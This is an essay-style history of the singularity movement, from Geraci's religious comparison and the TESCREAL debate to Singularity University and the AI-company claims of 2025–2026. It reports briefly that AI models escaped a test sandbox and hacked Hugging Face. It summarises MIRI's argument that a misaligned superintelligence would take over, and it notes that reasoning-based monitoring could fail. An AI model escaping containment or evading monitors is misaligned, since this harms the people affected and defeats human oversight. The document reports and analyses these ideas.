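Horgan was harsher the following year. In his essay "Science Cult", he admitted that part of him enjoyed imagining an IQ of 1,000, but he warned against "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science". A Scientific American writer who quotes the essay attended a singularity gathering and met people who wore S lapel pins and eagerly discussed their personal theories of consciousness. The pins show that people felt they belonged to a group, but many groups that are not cults have badges too.

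### Geraci's Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a religious studies scholar at Manhattan College, made the comparison in much more detail. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, uses the term "Apocalyptic AI" for a kind of popular science book that promises immortality through uploading. His main examples are two books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and two by Kurzweil. He compares them with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation:

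| | Ancient apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | The forces of evil make good people suffer | Bodies limit what people can learn, and then die |
| What will end it, and when | God, soon | The evolution of technology, soon |
| Why it is certain | God has planned it | Progress is inevitable |
| The new world | A kingdom without evil | Cyberspace |
| The new body | Glorified and angelic | A robot or virtual body |
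| The dead | They rise again | Computers simulate them so well that the copy is as good as the original |

Some other authors he discusses fit less well. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies.

Geraci points out that Kurzweil called this work a "spiritual quest" and wrote about the need for a new religion, and he thinks commentators have missed how honest this was. To decide whether transhumanism counts as a religion, he borrows a definition from the historian David Chidester, for whom religion is the "negotiation of what it means to be human" in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism clearly fits this definition, but the definition is so broad that it would probably also cover a secular argument about whether apes should have rights and whether robots might deserve them one day.

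Geraci ran a survey to find out how far these ideas had spread, promoting it through robots.net and elsewhere. He found that 30% of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book. He also visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked. Many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims, although quite a few of the graduate students knew the ideas from science fiction.

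These results support a fairly modest conclusion. Hobbyists read the books, but professional roboticists rarely talked about them, and Geraci agrees that robotics research doesn't depend on promises of immortality. The survey is also weak evidence of belief, because the people who answered it online may have been unusually interested in robots and books, and many people read Kurzweil to disagree with him.

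Geraci also found the ideas in government. A 2007 report by the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress cited Kurzweil and discussed the singularity as a reason to take nanotechnology seriously. Kurzweil had earlier spoken in Congress for a nanotechnology bill, and Geraci credits him and other advocates with persuading Congress to double its spending on that research. But nanotechnology also had supporters who only wanted better materials and medicines, and Geraci cannot separate their influence from Kurzweil's.

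Geraci's larger claim is that beliefs about uploading and transcendent machines are "the result of" the apocalyptic tradition in Western culture. He tries to support this with a comparison to Japan. In Shinto, objects that people have made can hold sacred power, as can trees and rivers, and Shinto priests often performed ceremonies when factories installed their first robots. Japanese writers on robots also connected them with religion, but did not promise an escape from the body.

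The comparison is a good idea, because if the same story had appeared everywhere, the technology would have been the likelier cause. But Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and Geraci says scholars need far more data. The similarities in the table could also have a simpler explanation. Anyone who fears death and tries to imagine a remedy will probably think of a body that lasts, a better place to live and the return of lost friends, whether or not they have heard of Revelation. Geraci partly concedes this when he says nobody could have predicted uploading from studying ancient Christianity.

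### What the school's supporters believed

Geraci considered Singularity University the most dramatic evidence of the movement's power. He thought people were willing to pay for a school because Kurzweil had persuaded enough of them that the singularity and uploading were inevitable. Geraci reasoned that because the school used Kurzweil's books as textbooks, its teachers and students must assume that businesses needed to prepare for an "AI apocalypse".

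Geraci relied on the school's website and press reports for this part of his article, but people who spent time at the school describe it as more concerned with business than with the singularity. It isn't specifically for transhumanists, and it doesn't teach transhumanism as such.

A sponsor could therefore support the school because it wanted contacts, publicity or early news of useful technology. Religious hopes may still have played a part. The school promised that technology could solve humanity's greatest problems, and Geraci describes support for it as faith that digital technology will save humankind. That description fits Diamandis better than the claim about uploading does, but it would also fit many technology companies that have nothing to do with the singularity.

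### Whether the resemblance matters

Kurzweil answers doubters by appealing to his exponential curves. Yudkowsky gave a different answer in his manifesto, before most of these critics wrote. He insisted that the singularity would be a natural event.

Both replies are about whether the singularity will happen. They answer Horgan better than Geraci, who sets that question aside and asks why the public finds these promises attractive, and what happens when officials who decide on funding do too. A graph of computer prices can't answer Geraci's questions. Nor can it settle Horgan's doubts about uploading, since cheap computing doesn't show that a copy of a person would be that person.

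A claim can resemble a religious one and still be true. Astronomers expect the Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. This sounds like scripture, but people believe it because of the physics. Likewise, the resemblance between an intelligence explosion and the Book of Revelation doesn't make the arguments for an intelligence explosion any better or worse.

The resemblance matters more to someone who relies on believers' opinions. Suppose a man who longs to live forever would endorse the singularity 90% of the time if the evidence for it were good and 80% if it were bad. His endorsement multiplies the odds that the evidence is good by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so a listener learns almost nothing from it. If a woman without that longing would endorse the singularity 90% of the time on good evidence and 10% on bad, her endorsement multiplies the odds by nine.

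Critics can test for this kind of wishful thinking, and Armstrong and Sotala had found little sign of it in people's predicted dates for AI. But that test covers only the dates, and people could still accept poor arguments for uploading because they want so much to live forever.

The comparison also fits some members of the movement much better than others. In the ancient texts and in Kurzweil's books, a good ending is more or less certain. But Vinge listed human extinction among the possible results, and by 2004 Yudkowsky thought that disaster was much easier to produce than success, a belief that may well be wrong but offers very little comfort.

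### Lanier and the problems of the present

Other critics objected to what the belief might do to people. Geraci reports that Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, complained in 2010 that books about the singularity were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the rapture in evangelical bookshops. Geraci lists him with Horgan, Nordmann and Bill Joy among writers who criticised this kind of religiosity. Some of them thought it dangerous because it discourages people from valuing human bodies and lives and distracts them from present problems.

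Believers reply that future technology will solve most of these problems. Whether this is a good answer depends on the forecast. If superintelligence arrives in ten years and ends poverty, a decade spent hastening it might do more good than a decade spent on wells and clinics, but if it takes a hundred years or goes badly, several generations will have gone without them. In 2010 Geraci thought it was too early to say whether the movement would weaken campaigns for social justice or the environment. In 2024 two critics said the movement was already doing harm.

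### The TESCREAL paper

In April 2024 the journal First Monday published a paper by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who had once belonged to one of the movements it criticised. They treated the singularity movement as one part of a larger group of ideologies that they called TESCREAL. The letters T and E stand for transhumanism and Extropianism, and the others for:

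- Singularitarianism. Torres defines it in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* as the idea that the singularity will play an integral role in bringing about a technological utopia.
- Cosmism. In the modern version, which comes from Ben Goertzel, people merge with technology, spread through space and eventually engineer space and time.
- Rationalism. This means the community around LessWrong, which tries to improve how people think and decide.
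- Effective altruism. Its members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism. This is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Torres explains that the acronym began as a convenience, because so many of the people in the paper belonged to several of these movements that listing every movement each time became tedious. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru says that she wanted to write about the influence of eugenics on AI and was surprised to find that the link was "direct". Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), also hoped to create beings that would go beyond humanity.

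The paper is often reduced to the claim that people who worry about AI are eugenicists. Gebru and Torres actually make several claims, which Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper, and DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's own institute, help to separate:

1. Ancestry. The first wave of eugenicists, starting with Francis Galton, tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Twentieth-century eugenicists also developed transhumanism, and the other ideologies are closely connected to it. All seven therefore have "a common genealogy going back to first-wave eugenics".
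2. Method. A second wave hopes to improve people within a single generation through genetic engineering and other technologies. The seven ideologies are examples of this second wave.
3. Attitudes. The racism, sexism, ableism and class prejudice of the first wave are still widespread in the movement to build AGI.
4. Motive. These ideologies drive the race to build AGI, although not everyone who works on it accepts them.
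5. Safety. Engineers can test a system built for a particular job, but nobody can design appropriate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything.

They also argue that fear of AGI and enthusiasm for it are closely related. Yudkowsky expects AGI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks developing it is a moral duty, but in Torres's view both want much the same future among the stars and disagree about whether AGI will deliver it. Like Geraci, Torres calls this a secular religion, in which people who no longer believe in God try to build one.

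### How strong the evidence is

Public sources provide good evidence of overlapping membership. Yudkowsky, for example, was on the Extropians' mailing list before he founded LessWrong. Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement and became one of the founders of longtermism.

The claim about ancestry is harder to assess. Torres's main example is the biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. That connects eugenics with early transhumanism, but the Extropians who started the organised movement in the 1980s could have reached similar ideas by another route. Goertzel traced their creed to Ayn Rand and Nietzsche. To show a continuous line of descent, a historian would have to show that the Extropians took ideas from Huxley as well as the word "transhumanism".

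Even a proven line of descent from eugenics would leave open what made eugenics wrong. If it was the compulsion, such as governments sterilising people against their will, then adults who choose to alter their own bodies are doing something very different. Defenders call this "liberal eugenics". Torres answers that such a programme would come to restrict people's freedom in practice. This seems possible, since parents might feel forced to enhance their children once others had, but it is a prediction that the history of the 1920s can't settle.

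To support the claim about attitudes, Torres cites a racist e-mail that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in the 1990s. Bostrom has apologised for using a slur in it, but Torres says he didn't withdraw its claim about race and intelligence. Torres also cites a passage in which Bostrom worries that less intellectually gifted people might have more children, and points to prominent longtermists who quote the political scientist Charles Murray with approval.

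These examples are a fair reason for concern about the people in them, but they can't show how common such views are. Torres says the attitudes "pop up everywhere" once someone starts looking for them, and describes one early article as a catalogue of the more shocking cases. Such a catalogue leaves out everyone who said nothing offensive. To show that prejudice was widespread, a researcher would need to sample members at random and compare them with, say, other academics and engineers.

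Torres is also inconsistent about who counts as a TESCREAList. One definition in the Truthdig article is someone who "endorses most or all" of the seven ideologies, which would mean at least four. A later definition is anyone "linked to more than one", which could include someone who only has a friend in each of two movements. The second definition covers far more people, and meeting it is much weaker evidence of what they believe.

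Torres's definition of singularitarianism has a similar problem. It includes belief in a utopia, which Yudkowsky's manifesto did not require of members. The definition fits Kurzweil's readers much better than it fits the Institute.

The claim about safety doesn't depend on any of this history. According to an abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres think that engineers can use standard principles to evaluate systems with specific applications, but not "undefined systems". Developers can test a general system on many particular jobs, but not on everything people will ask it to do. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with a well-defined purpose instead.

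### The replies

Ozy Brennan wrote the most detailed reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, for Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that the label has one use, which is to identify assumptions shared by people who disagree. A medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats arguing would notice how much they agreed about voting and free speech. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligence should spread to the stars. People in Silicon Valley often don't notice these assumptions because almost everyone around them shares them.

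Brennan objects that Torres treats a set of background assumptions as a single creed. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the same point when he joked that he had apparently become great friends with the cosmists without ever having met one.

The longest part of the dispute is about longtermism. Torres argues that it can justify almost any sacrifice, because Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. Cutting the risk of extinction by only one part in 10⁴⁰ would then save 10¹⁸ future lives on average, more than a hundred million times the number of people now alive. Harming people today could seem minor by comparison.

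Brennan replies that philosophers generally treat such arguments as paradoxes to solve, and that people who worry about AI usually think the danger is large and close, so they don't need to appeal to the interests of future people. Lowering the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point would save 80 million of today's eight billion people on average. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is over facts, because whether someone puts AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they expect it to cause extinction within thirty years.

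This is a good answer to the charge that longtermists ignore the living, but it doesn't remove the danger that Torres describes. A person who is certain of a catastrophe can justify extreme measures whether or not they count trillions of future people. Torres's example is Yudkowsky's support for military strikes on data centres even at the risk of nuclear war. Brennan says Yudkowsky was proposing to enforce an international treaty, and that governments have weighed nuclear risks against other dangers since 1945. Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research, and Brennan asks how anyone would enforce that without threatening force.

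James Hughes, director of the transhumanist think tank IEET, and Eli Sennesh, a neuroscience researcher at Vanderbilt University, attacked the concept of TESCREAL from the left. In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they argue that critics have bundled together philosophies that contradict one another and blamed the result on a Silicon Valley elite. They accept that these philosophies have flaws, but think the left should answer with a better vision of the future. They were still making the case in July 2025, when they discussed the "limits of bourgeois futurism" on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

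Hughes is some evidence against treating transhumanism as reactionary, since he is a transhumanist who leans socialist and criticizes the technology industry's version of it. But "conspiracy theory" is too strong a description of the paper, because a conspiracy involves secret cooperation, and the friendships, donations and mailing lists that Gebru and Torres describe are mostly public.

Another reply, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, uses the critics' own method against them. It traces their language about millenarianism to theological arguments of the early and middle twentieth century, which influenced parts of the political left without most people noticing. This may be true, but it is no better as a refutation than pointing out that a believer in the singularity sounds like a prophet.

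Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies machine intelligence, raised the objection that bears most directly on the claim about motive. He called the TESCREAL account highly polemical and said it ignored many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which doesn't answer the point about history. Researchers were trying to build machines with general intelligence decades before the Extropians existed, and Good published his argument in 1965. Gebru could respond that other scholars have found eugenic ideas among the founders of AI too.

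Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profits, and says only that ideology is an equally essential part of the explanation. One of Torres's examples is Jaan Tallinn's early investment in DeepMind, but Tallinn's share was small. Thiel's larger investment is better evidence that people from the movement helped start AGI companies, but it is much weaker evidence about why companies with no ties to the movement later spent far more on the same goal.

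## The company and the movement's ideas, 2020 to 2026

After the cuts of 2019, Singularity University continued as a business that taught executives about technology. The word "singularity" spread far beyond the company. By 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was using it for something he thought had already begun, while the people who had first organised around the word were asking governments to stop the work he was doing.

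### The company after the cuts

The pandemic was awkward for a company that made its money from in-person events. In January 2021 Diamandis held the yearly summit of Abundance360, his membership programme for entrepreneurs, at a studio in the Los Angeles area, although California was restricting indoor gatherings. MIT Technology Review reported the next month that most people there wore no masks and that tickets cost up to $30,000. The organisers relied on repeated testing, but tests often miss people in the first days of an infection, as Diamandis, who trained as a doctor, was well placed to know. More than twenty people caught Covid-19, including Diamandis, who apologised on his blog and wrote that he had been wrong to think he could create an "immunity bubble".

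WestRiver Group has been the company's lead investor since 2016, according to Singularity University's staff profile *Aaron Vaccaro*. Vaccaro became the company's president in 2023 after working as a vice president at WestRiver, where he is still an operating partner, an ordinary arrangement for an investor-backed business.

Singularity University's main product is still its executive course. *The Singularity Executive Program* advertises five days at a hotel in Mountain View in May 2027 for $15,900, with at most 120 people. That is $3,180 a day, about 86% more than the top daily price in December 2012, while American consumer prices rose by less than half. A full class brings in $1.9 million. The company gives 120 as both its average class size and its limit, so either every class is full or the two figures have been confused. Rob Nail, the chief executive who left in 2019, has returned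 to teach a session on jobs subtitled "How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love A.I." The company also advertised a three-day version of the course in Dubai for May 2026.

Since August 2025 Singularity University has offered a cheaper introduction online, with courses from $449, about one thirty-fifth of the price of the executive course. They include "Exponential Primer", a 15-hour class by Diamandis (Singularity University, 2025). The lower price partly answers the complaint of Nikola Danaylov, who had wanted the school to give its recorded lectures away.

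Abundance360 is the most expensive tier, with more than 600 members who run companies ranging from $10 million to $10 billion. Diamandis promises to run it for 25 years, from 2013 to 2038, and to guide its members "through to what Ray Kurzweil calls the 'singularity'", although in 2009 he said he was not predicting one. The programme is due to end seven years before Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Diamandis based the 25-year term on advice rather than a forecast. His personal coach, Dan Sullivan, told him that entrepreneurs would take the programme more seriously if he committed to it for that long.

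### What the company tells its customers about AI

The February 2026 issue of Singularity University's newsletter, *The Singularity Monthly*, expressed doubt that larger language models would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence. It relied mainly on the views of two researchers who had left large AI companies to look for better methods. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", because a model learns very little after release. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, wanted machines that learn how the physical world works by watching video. The newsletter added that language models might still help researchers find what comes next.

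Seven weeks later the mood had changed. In Singularity University's *The Abundance Summit made one thing clear*, Cody Hanson, a marketing manager at the company, reports from Diamandis's 2026 summit that "the timeline moved up". Diamandis told the audience that humanoid robots would work for under a dollar an hour by the mid-2030s. Hanson also repeats Elon Musk's prediction that the world economy will be ten times bigger in ten years, and calls this possible. That would require growth of about 26% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades. To explain the difference, Hanson offers only the general argument that several technologies are improving at once.

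The risk Hanson discusses is mostly that institutions move more slowly than technology. He thinks the main challenge will be "the quality of our choices". In a conversation that Altucher describes in *The Next Big Pandemic*, Diamandis warns of a "pandemic of fear" about jobs and AI, which he blames on films such as *Terminator*. Neither man seems much concerned with a machine that competently pursues the wrong goal. The company does give its teachers some room to cover this. One sample timetable from Singularity University included a session by Nell Watson on keeping human oversight as AI becomes more autonomous. The newer sample has no such session, but it has a workshop in which executives build a small AI and compare what they intended with what they made, which is a fair introduction to Yudkowsky's problem.

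The company's publications changed in a similar way. In February 2023 Singularity University released a podcast called "The Existential Threat of AI Alignment". The company's titles from the first seven months of 2026 are about competing in an "AI-native" world, robots, quantum computers, the economy and AI in science. Abundance360's *Abundance Summit 2027* promises a world of autonomous agents that work "alongside humans to solve problems", though agents of this kind have already broken into another company's computers.

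### The word reaches the AI companies

Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity", published in June 2025, begins with the sentence "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The event horizon is Vinge's image for a point beyond which the future can't be predicted, but Altman went on to predict it. He expected systems that find new insights in 2026 and robots that do useful work in the physical world in 2027, and he thought people would get used to each wonder and then demand the next. "The Gentle Singularity" thus combines Vinge's vocabulary with Kurzweil's smooth curve, a contradiction that Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2007. Altman also borrowed from Good when he called the help that AI already gave to AI researchers "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which each AI helps to make a better one.

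A year later Altman dropped the metaphor and said "We're now, like, in the singularity" on a podcast released on 25 July 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He recalled that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment over lunch "in a very not-serious way", and he expected it to be "hugely positive". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were apparently looking for material to help them complete a cybersecurity test.

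Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had also written about the singularity in May, but much less cheerfully than Altman. In *Import AI 458*, an issue of his newsletter, he asked how to "get my mind right with living through the singularity". He thought that companies and countries were too busy competing to deal properly with the danger to humanity (Clark, 2026).

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney answered Altman within the week. In University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'* (2026), they take Vinge's definition to have two parts, a machine that keeps improving itself and a machine that exceeds human intelligence. They argue that current systems do neither:

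- Self-improvement. Training fixes the billions of numbers inside a language model, and using the model doesn't change them. The model that broke into Hugging Face "learned nothing from what it did". To make a better one, people have to start another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of energy.
- Exceeding people. There is no single ladder that machines and people both climb. AI is already far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that a child can do.

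The first point is true but doesn't settle the matter, because Good's argument was about a machine that designs its successor, and such a machine doesn't have to change itself. Riemer and Peter accept that models already help by generating training data and writing code, but reply that people still start every loop. That matters a great deal for control but much less for speed, because a person can take a minute to start a process that then does a year's work. The second point is stronger, since Altman never said which abilities he meant. But an intelligence explosion needs machines that are better than people at AI research, and a machine could reach that level even if it couldn't do physical tasks such as tying a shoelace.

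They also object to the idea that the agents in the Hugging Face hack "went rogue". They argue that the models simply optimised for the test they had been given, and that OpenAI's security was at fault. Yudkowsky could agree with all of this and draw the opposite lesson, because the AI in his Riemann hypothesis example also did exactly what its makers had asked.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the chief executives had defined "singularity." In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he therefore tried several definitions and argued that none had been met. People have not merged with machines, and they can still see some way into the future. Current AI also falls short of Good's machine that surpasses every person at everything. By Marcus's count, it can do at most two of the ten tasks he had earlier chosen for a bet on AI's progress. He thinks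 superintelligence will most likely not arrive this decade.

Marcus is less convincing on control. He says people could still switch AI off and that greed is the main reason they don't. If he is right about greed, nobody who could switch it off wants to. Vinge had expected competition to keep people from doing so.

### Abundance, acceleration and a halt

Three groups now carry on different parts of the movement. All three expect AI to become enormously powerful soon, but they disagree about almost everything people should do about it.

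Newsbomb's *Το 2031 θα ζούμε όλοι σαν εκατομμυριούχοι*, a Greek news report, summarises Diamandis's promise of abundance, in which most of humanity will have by 2031 what a household earning $1 million a year has today. To support this, he predicts that an AI doctor will cost up to $50 a month, a household robot $200, a robotic chef $300 and unlimited rides in driverless cars $50 to $100. He also expects robots to build a 5,000-square-foot house for $80,000.

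These four services come to between $550 and $650 a month, which would be very cheap for an American family. But according to the World Bank, nearly half of the world's people live on less than $8.30 a day, or about $250 a month. Most of them couldn't pay for all four. The house would cost $16 per square foot, around a tenth of what American builders charge now, and the buyer would still need land.

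Diamandis knows that cheap production isn't enough, and has taken up Musk's idea of a "universal high income" for everyone. When Diamandis asked how it might work, Musk answered, "this is my intuition but I don't know how to do it," according to *A Plan for UHI (Universal High Income)* in Diamandis's newsletter, Metatrends. Diamandis then turned to a proposal for how governments could fund it by Daniel Schreiber, who runs the insurance company Lemonade. *Do tech billionaires dream of shared abundance*, published by the University of Technology Sydney in September 2026, asks what mechanism would turn the new wealth into a penthouse for everyone, and its title suggests taxing billionaires. The question had become harder to ignore in June, when shares in Musk's company SpaceX began trading and his fortune passed $1.1 trillion. Fortune (2026) reports that when Diamandis asked him whether money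 was losing its value just as he became a multi-trillionaire, Musk replied, "Yeah, pretty much."

Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, care more about the speed of technological progress than about any particular result. The movement began online in 2022, and its name is a play on effective altruism. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote as "Beff Jezos" and whose chip company is Extropic. He argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours whatever captures and uses the most energy, that intelligence does this very well, and that people should therefore help intelligence grow, whether or not it stays biological. Even if the physics is right, that conclusion doesn't follow, just as a tumour's efficiency at capturing energy is no reason for doctors to help it grow.

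In his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Marc Andreessen defended the same attitude on more practical grounds, arguing that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI would have prevented. Yudkowsky made much the same argument for speed in 2000. On this point the accelerationists are closer to the original singularitarians than the Singularity Institute's successor is.

That successor, MIRI, now wants everyone to stop. In January 2024 it announced that technical research on making AI safe was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would concentrate on persuading governments and the public. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The argument runs roughly as follows:

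1. Developers grow modern AI systems by training and don't write their behaviour line by line, so they can't choose or inspect what a system ends up wanting.
2. Training produces wants that match its target only in the conditions of training. Evolution shaped people to eat energy-rich food, and they invented sweeteners with no energy in them.
3. A superintelligence with slightly wrong wants would use the world's resources for its own ends, and people would die as a side effect.
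4. Engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over. The methods then have to work the first time on one that isn't.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty that would bar anyone from owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring.

There is more evidence for the first two steps than there was in 2001, since developers regularly find behaviors in their systems that they didn't intend. The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth. If ability grows gradually, engineers can learn from a long series of systems, each only a little stronger than the last, before taking a small final step to a dangerous one. They can't do this if ability jumps. The certainty expressed in the title therefore depends heavily on Good's feedback loop, which many researchers doubt.

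### Do the returns diminish?

Researchers are much more willing to expect very capable machines than they were when the AAAI panel met in 2009. They still disagree, mostly about whether such machines would set off an intelligence explosion. In "The Singularity May Never Be Near" (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, accepted that machines might surpass people but doubted that they would then improve themselves at a runaway pace. He argued that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. Like Allen and Greaves, he also thought that progress might get harder as it went on.

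In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a claim as extraordinary as the singularity needs unusually good evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find. One slow step can hold up a whole process. Physical resources run out. In games such as chess and Go, steady gains in skill have needed exponentially more computing power. On the first point, he cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, who found that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

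A small model helps to show how much this proves. Let *A* be the quality of AI, *R* the research effort, and β a measure of how quickly research gets harder:

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *kR*/*A*^β

The left side is the percentage growth rate. When β is 1, every doubling of *A* halves the growth that a given effort buys. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero, as Walsh and Thorstad say. Now suppose that AI does the research, so that *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate becomes *kA*^(1−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year:

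| β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 2 weeks | infinitely many doublings in 3.4 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 17 months | 23 years | growth that keeps slowing |

An explosion can still happen with diminishing returns, as long as β is below 1. Thorstad's own example meets this condition. Chip density doubled about 21 times in the period while the effort needed rose 18-fold, so each doubling made the work only about 15% harder, which gives a β of about 0.2. Bloom and his colleagues estimated a β of about 3 for the American economy as a whole, which would stop the loop almost at once. AI research might have a β close to either figure.

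Thorstad reasonably replies that *R* won't rise in proportion to *A*, since a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much research. If useful research effort grew only with the logarithm of *A*, as his examples from games suggest, any β above zero would eventually outweigh the added effort. Slow steps would also limit progress. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly, but the last tenth, such as building factories and waiting for training runs, took as long as ever, progress would be at most ten times faster. That would still fit a decade of progress into a year, which most people living through it would probably call a singularity.

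The news of late 2026 doesn't show which case applies. On 1 December Altman said that progress had accelerated during the year and would accelerate again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). AI may have caused some of that acceleration, but companies also spent far more on chips and staff, which would speed up progress even without any feedback. In September more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Clark, tentatively extrapolated that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. This is a large forecast about *R*, but it gives no value for β. In November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also that they might not.

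### Two dates and several definitions

Kurzweil has kept his dates of 2029 and 2045, even though assessors judged most of his predictions for 2019 wrong. Origo's *Megvan a dátum* (2026), a Hungarian news report, repeats the dates from his latest book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He expects tiny robots in the blood to have connected people's brains to the cloud by 2045, and human intelligence to grow a millionfold.

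In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, published new estimates from a panel of AI experts and from "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Among those estimates, the median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. At first sight this makes 2029 look about twenty years too early and 2045 about right. The comparison is misleading, because the forecasts are about different things:

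| Who | When | What would exist |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2029 | AI at the human level, which he tied to a Turing test |
| Kurzweil | 2045 | People merged with machines |
| Institute's experts | 2050 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job |
| Institute's superforecasters | 2047 | The same |
| Sutskever | About 2030 to 2045 | AI that learns as people do |

A machine could easily meet the first standard and fail the third. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the program for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet requires two-hour interviews, which are much harder, but even a program that won it might be a mediocre lawyer. The Institute's panel could also be right about 2050 even if minds and machines never merge.

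The medians of 2050 and 2047 are conditional on the machine arriving before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of that chance was 80%. A forecaster who answered 2050 and 80% would reach an even chance overall after 2050, because the remaining 20% covers arrival after 2100 or never. However, the Institute has warned that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The safest reading is that specialists disagree by decades, and that 2029 is now well within the range that serious people discuss, which it wasn't when Kurzweil first proposed it.

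### The wish for a slower transition

In 2001 Yudkowsky expected safety to come from the machine's design. By 2026 much of the discussion was about how fast companies build it. Clark wrote in May that a coordinated global slowdown would probably be good, and that without one the race would continue. "Pacing the Frontier", a July letter, renewed the old wish for a safe transition, but pacing would let the work continue, whereas MIRI wants it to stop.

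OpenAI adopted a version of this on ChatGPT's fourth anniversary. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay that called for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. They said companies should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold of ability, under shared standards so that cautious companies don't lose out to careless ones. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, which is much the same condition Good attached to his machine in 1965.

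The difficulty is where to put the thresholds. OpenAI favours a measure called perplexity, used alongside other tests. It records how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives the correct pieces probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*)

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were picking at random among four options, and a lower score is better. The measure is precise and hard to dispute, but it covers only part of what makes a system dangerous. Two models with the same perplexity can behave very differently if one has had further training in long tasks, or has better tools and more computing time per answer.

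OpenAI also proposed that the first threshold should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. Models may reach that threshold sooner than the company would like. Developers now monitor them partly by reading the reasoning the models write out as they work. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman explains that this could become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it out. Altman says in the same report that it would be "very bad" if companies treated the next four years like the last four. In his remarks of 1 December, he looked forward to OpenAI's next class of models, which he expected to be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe.
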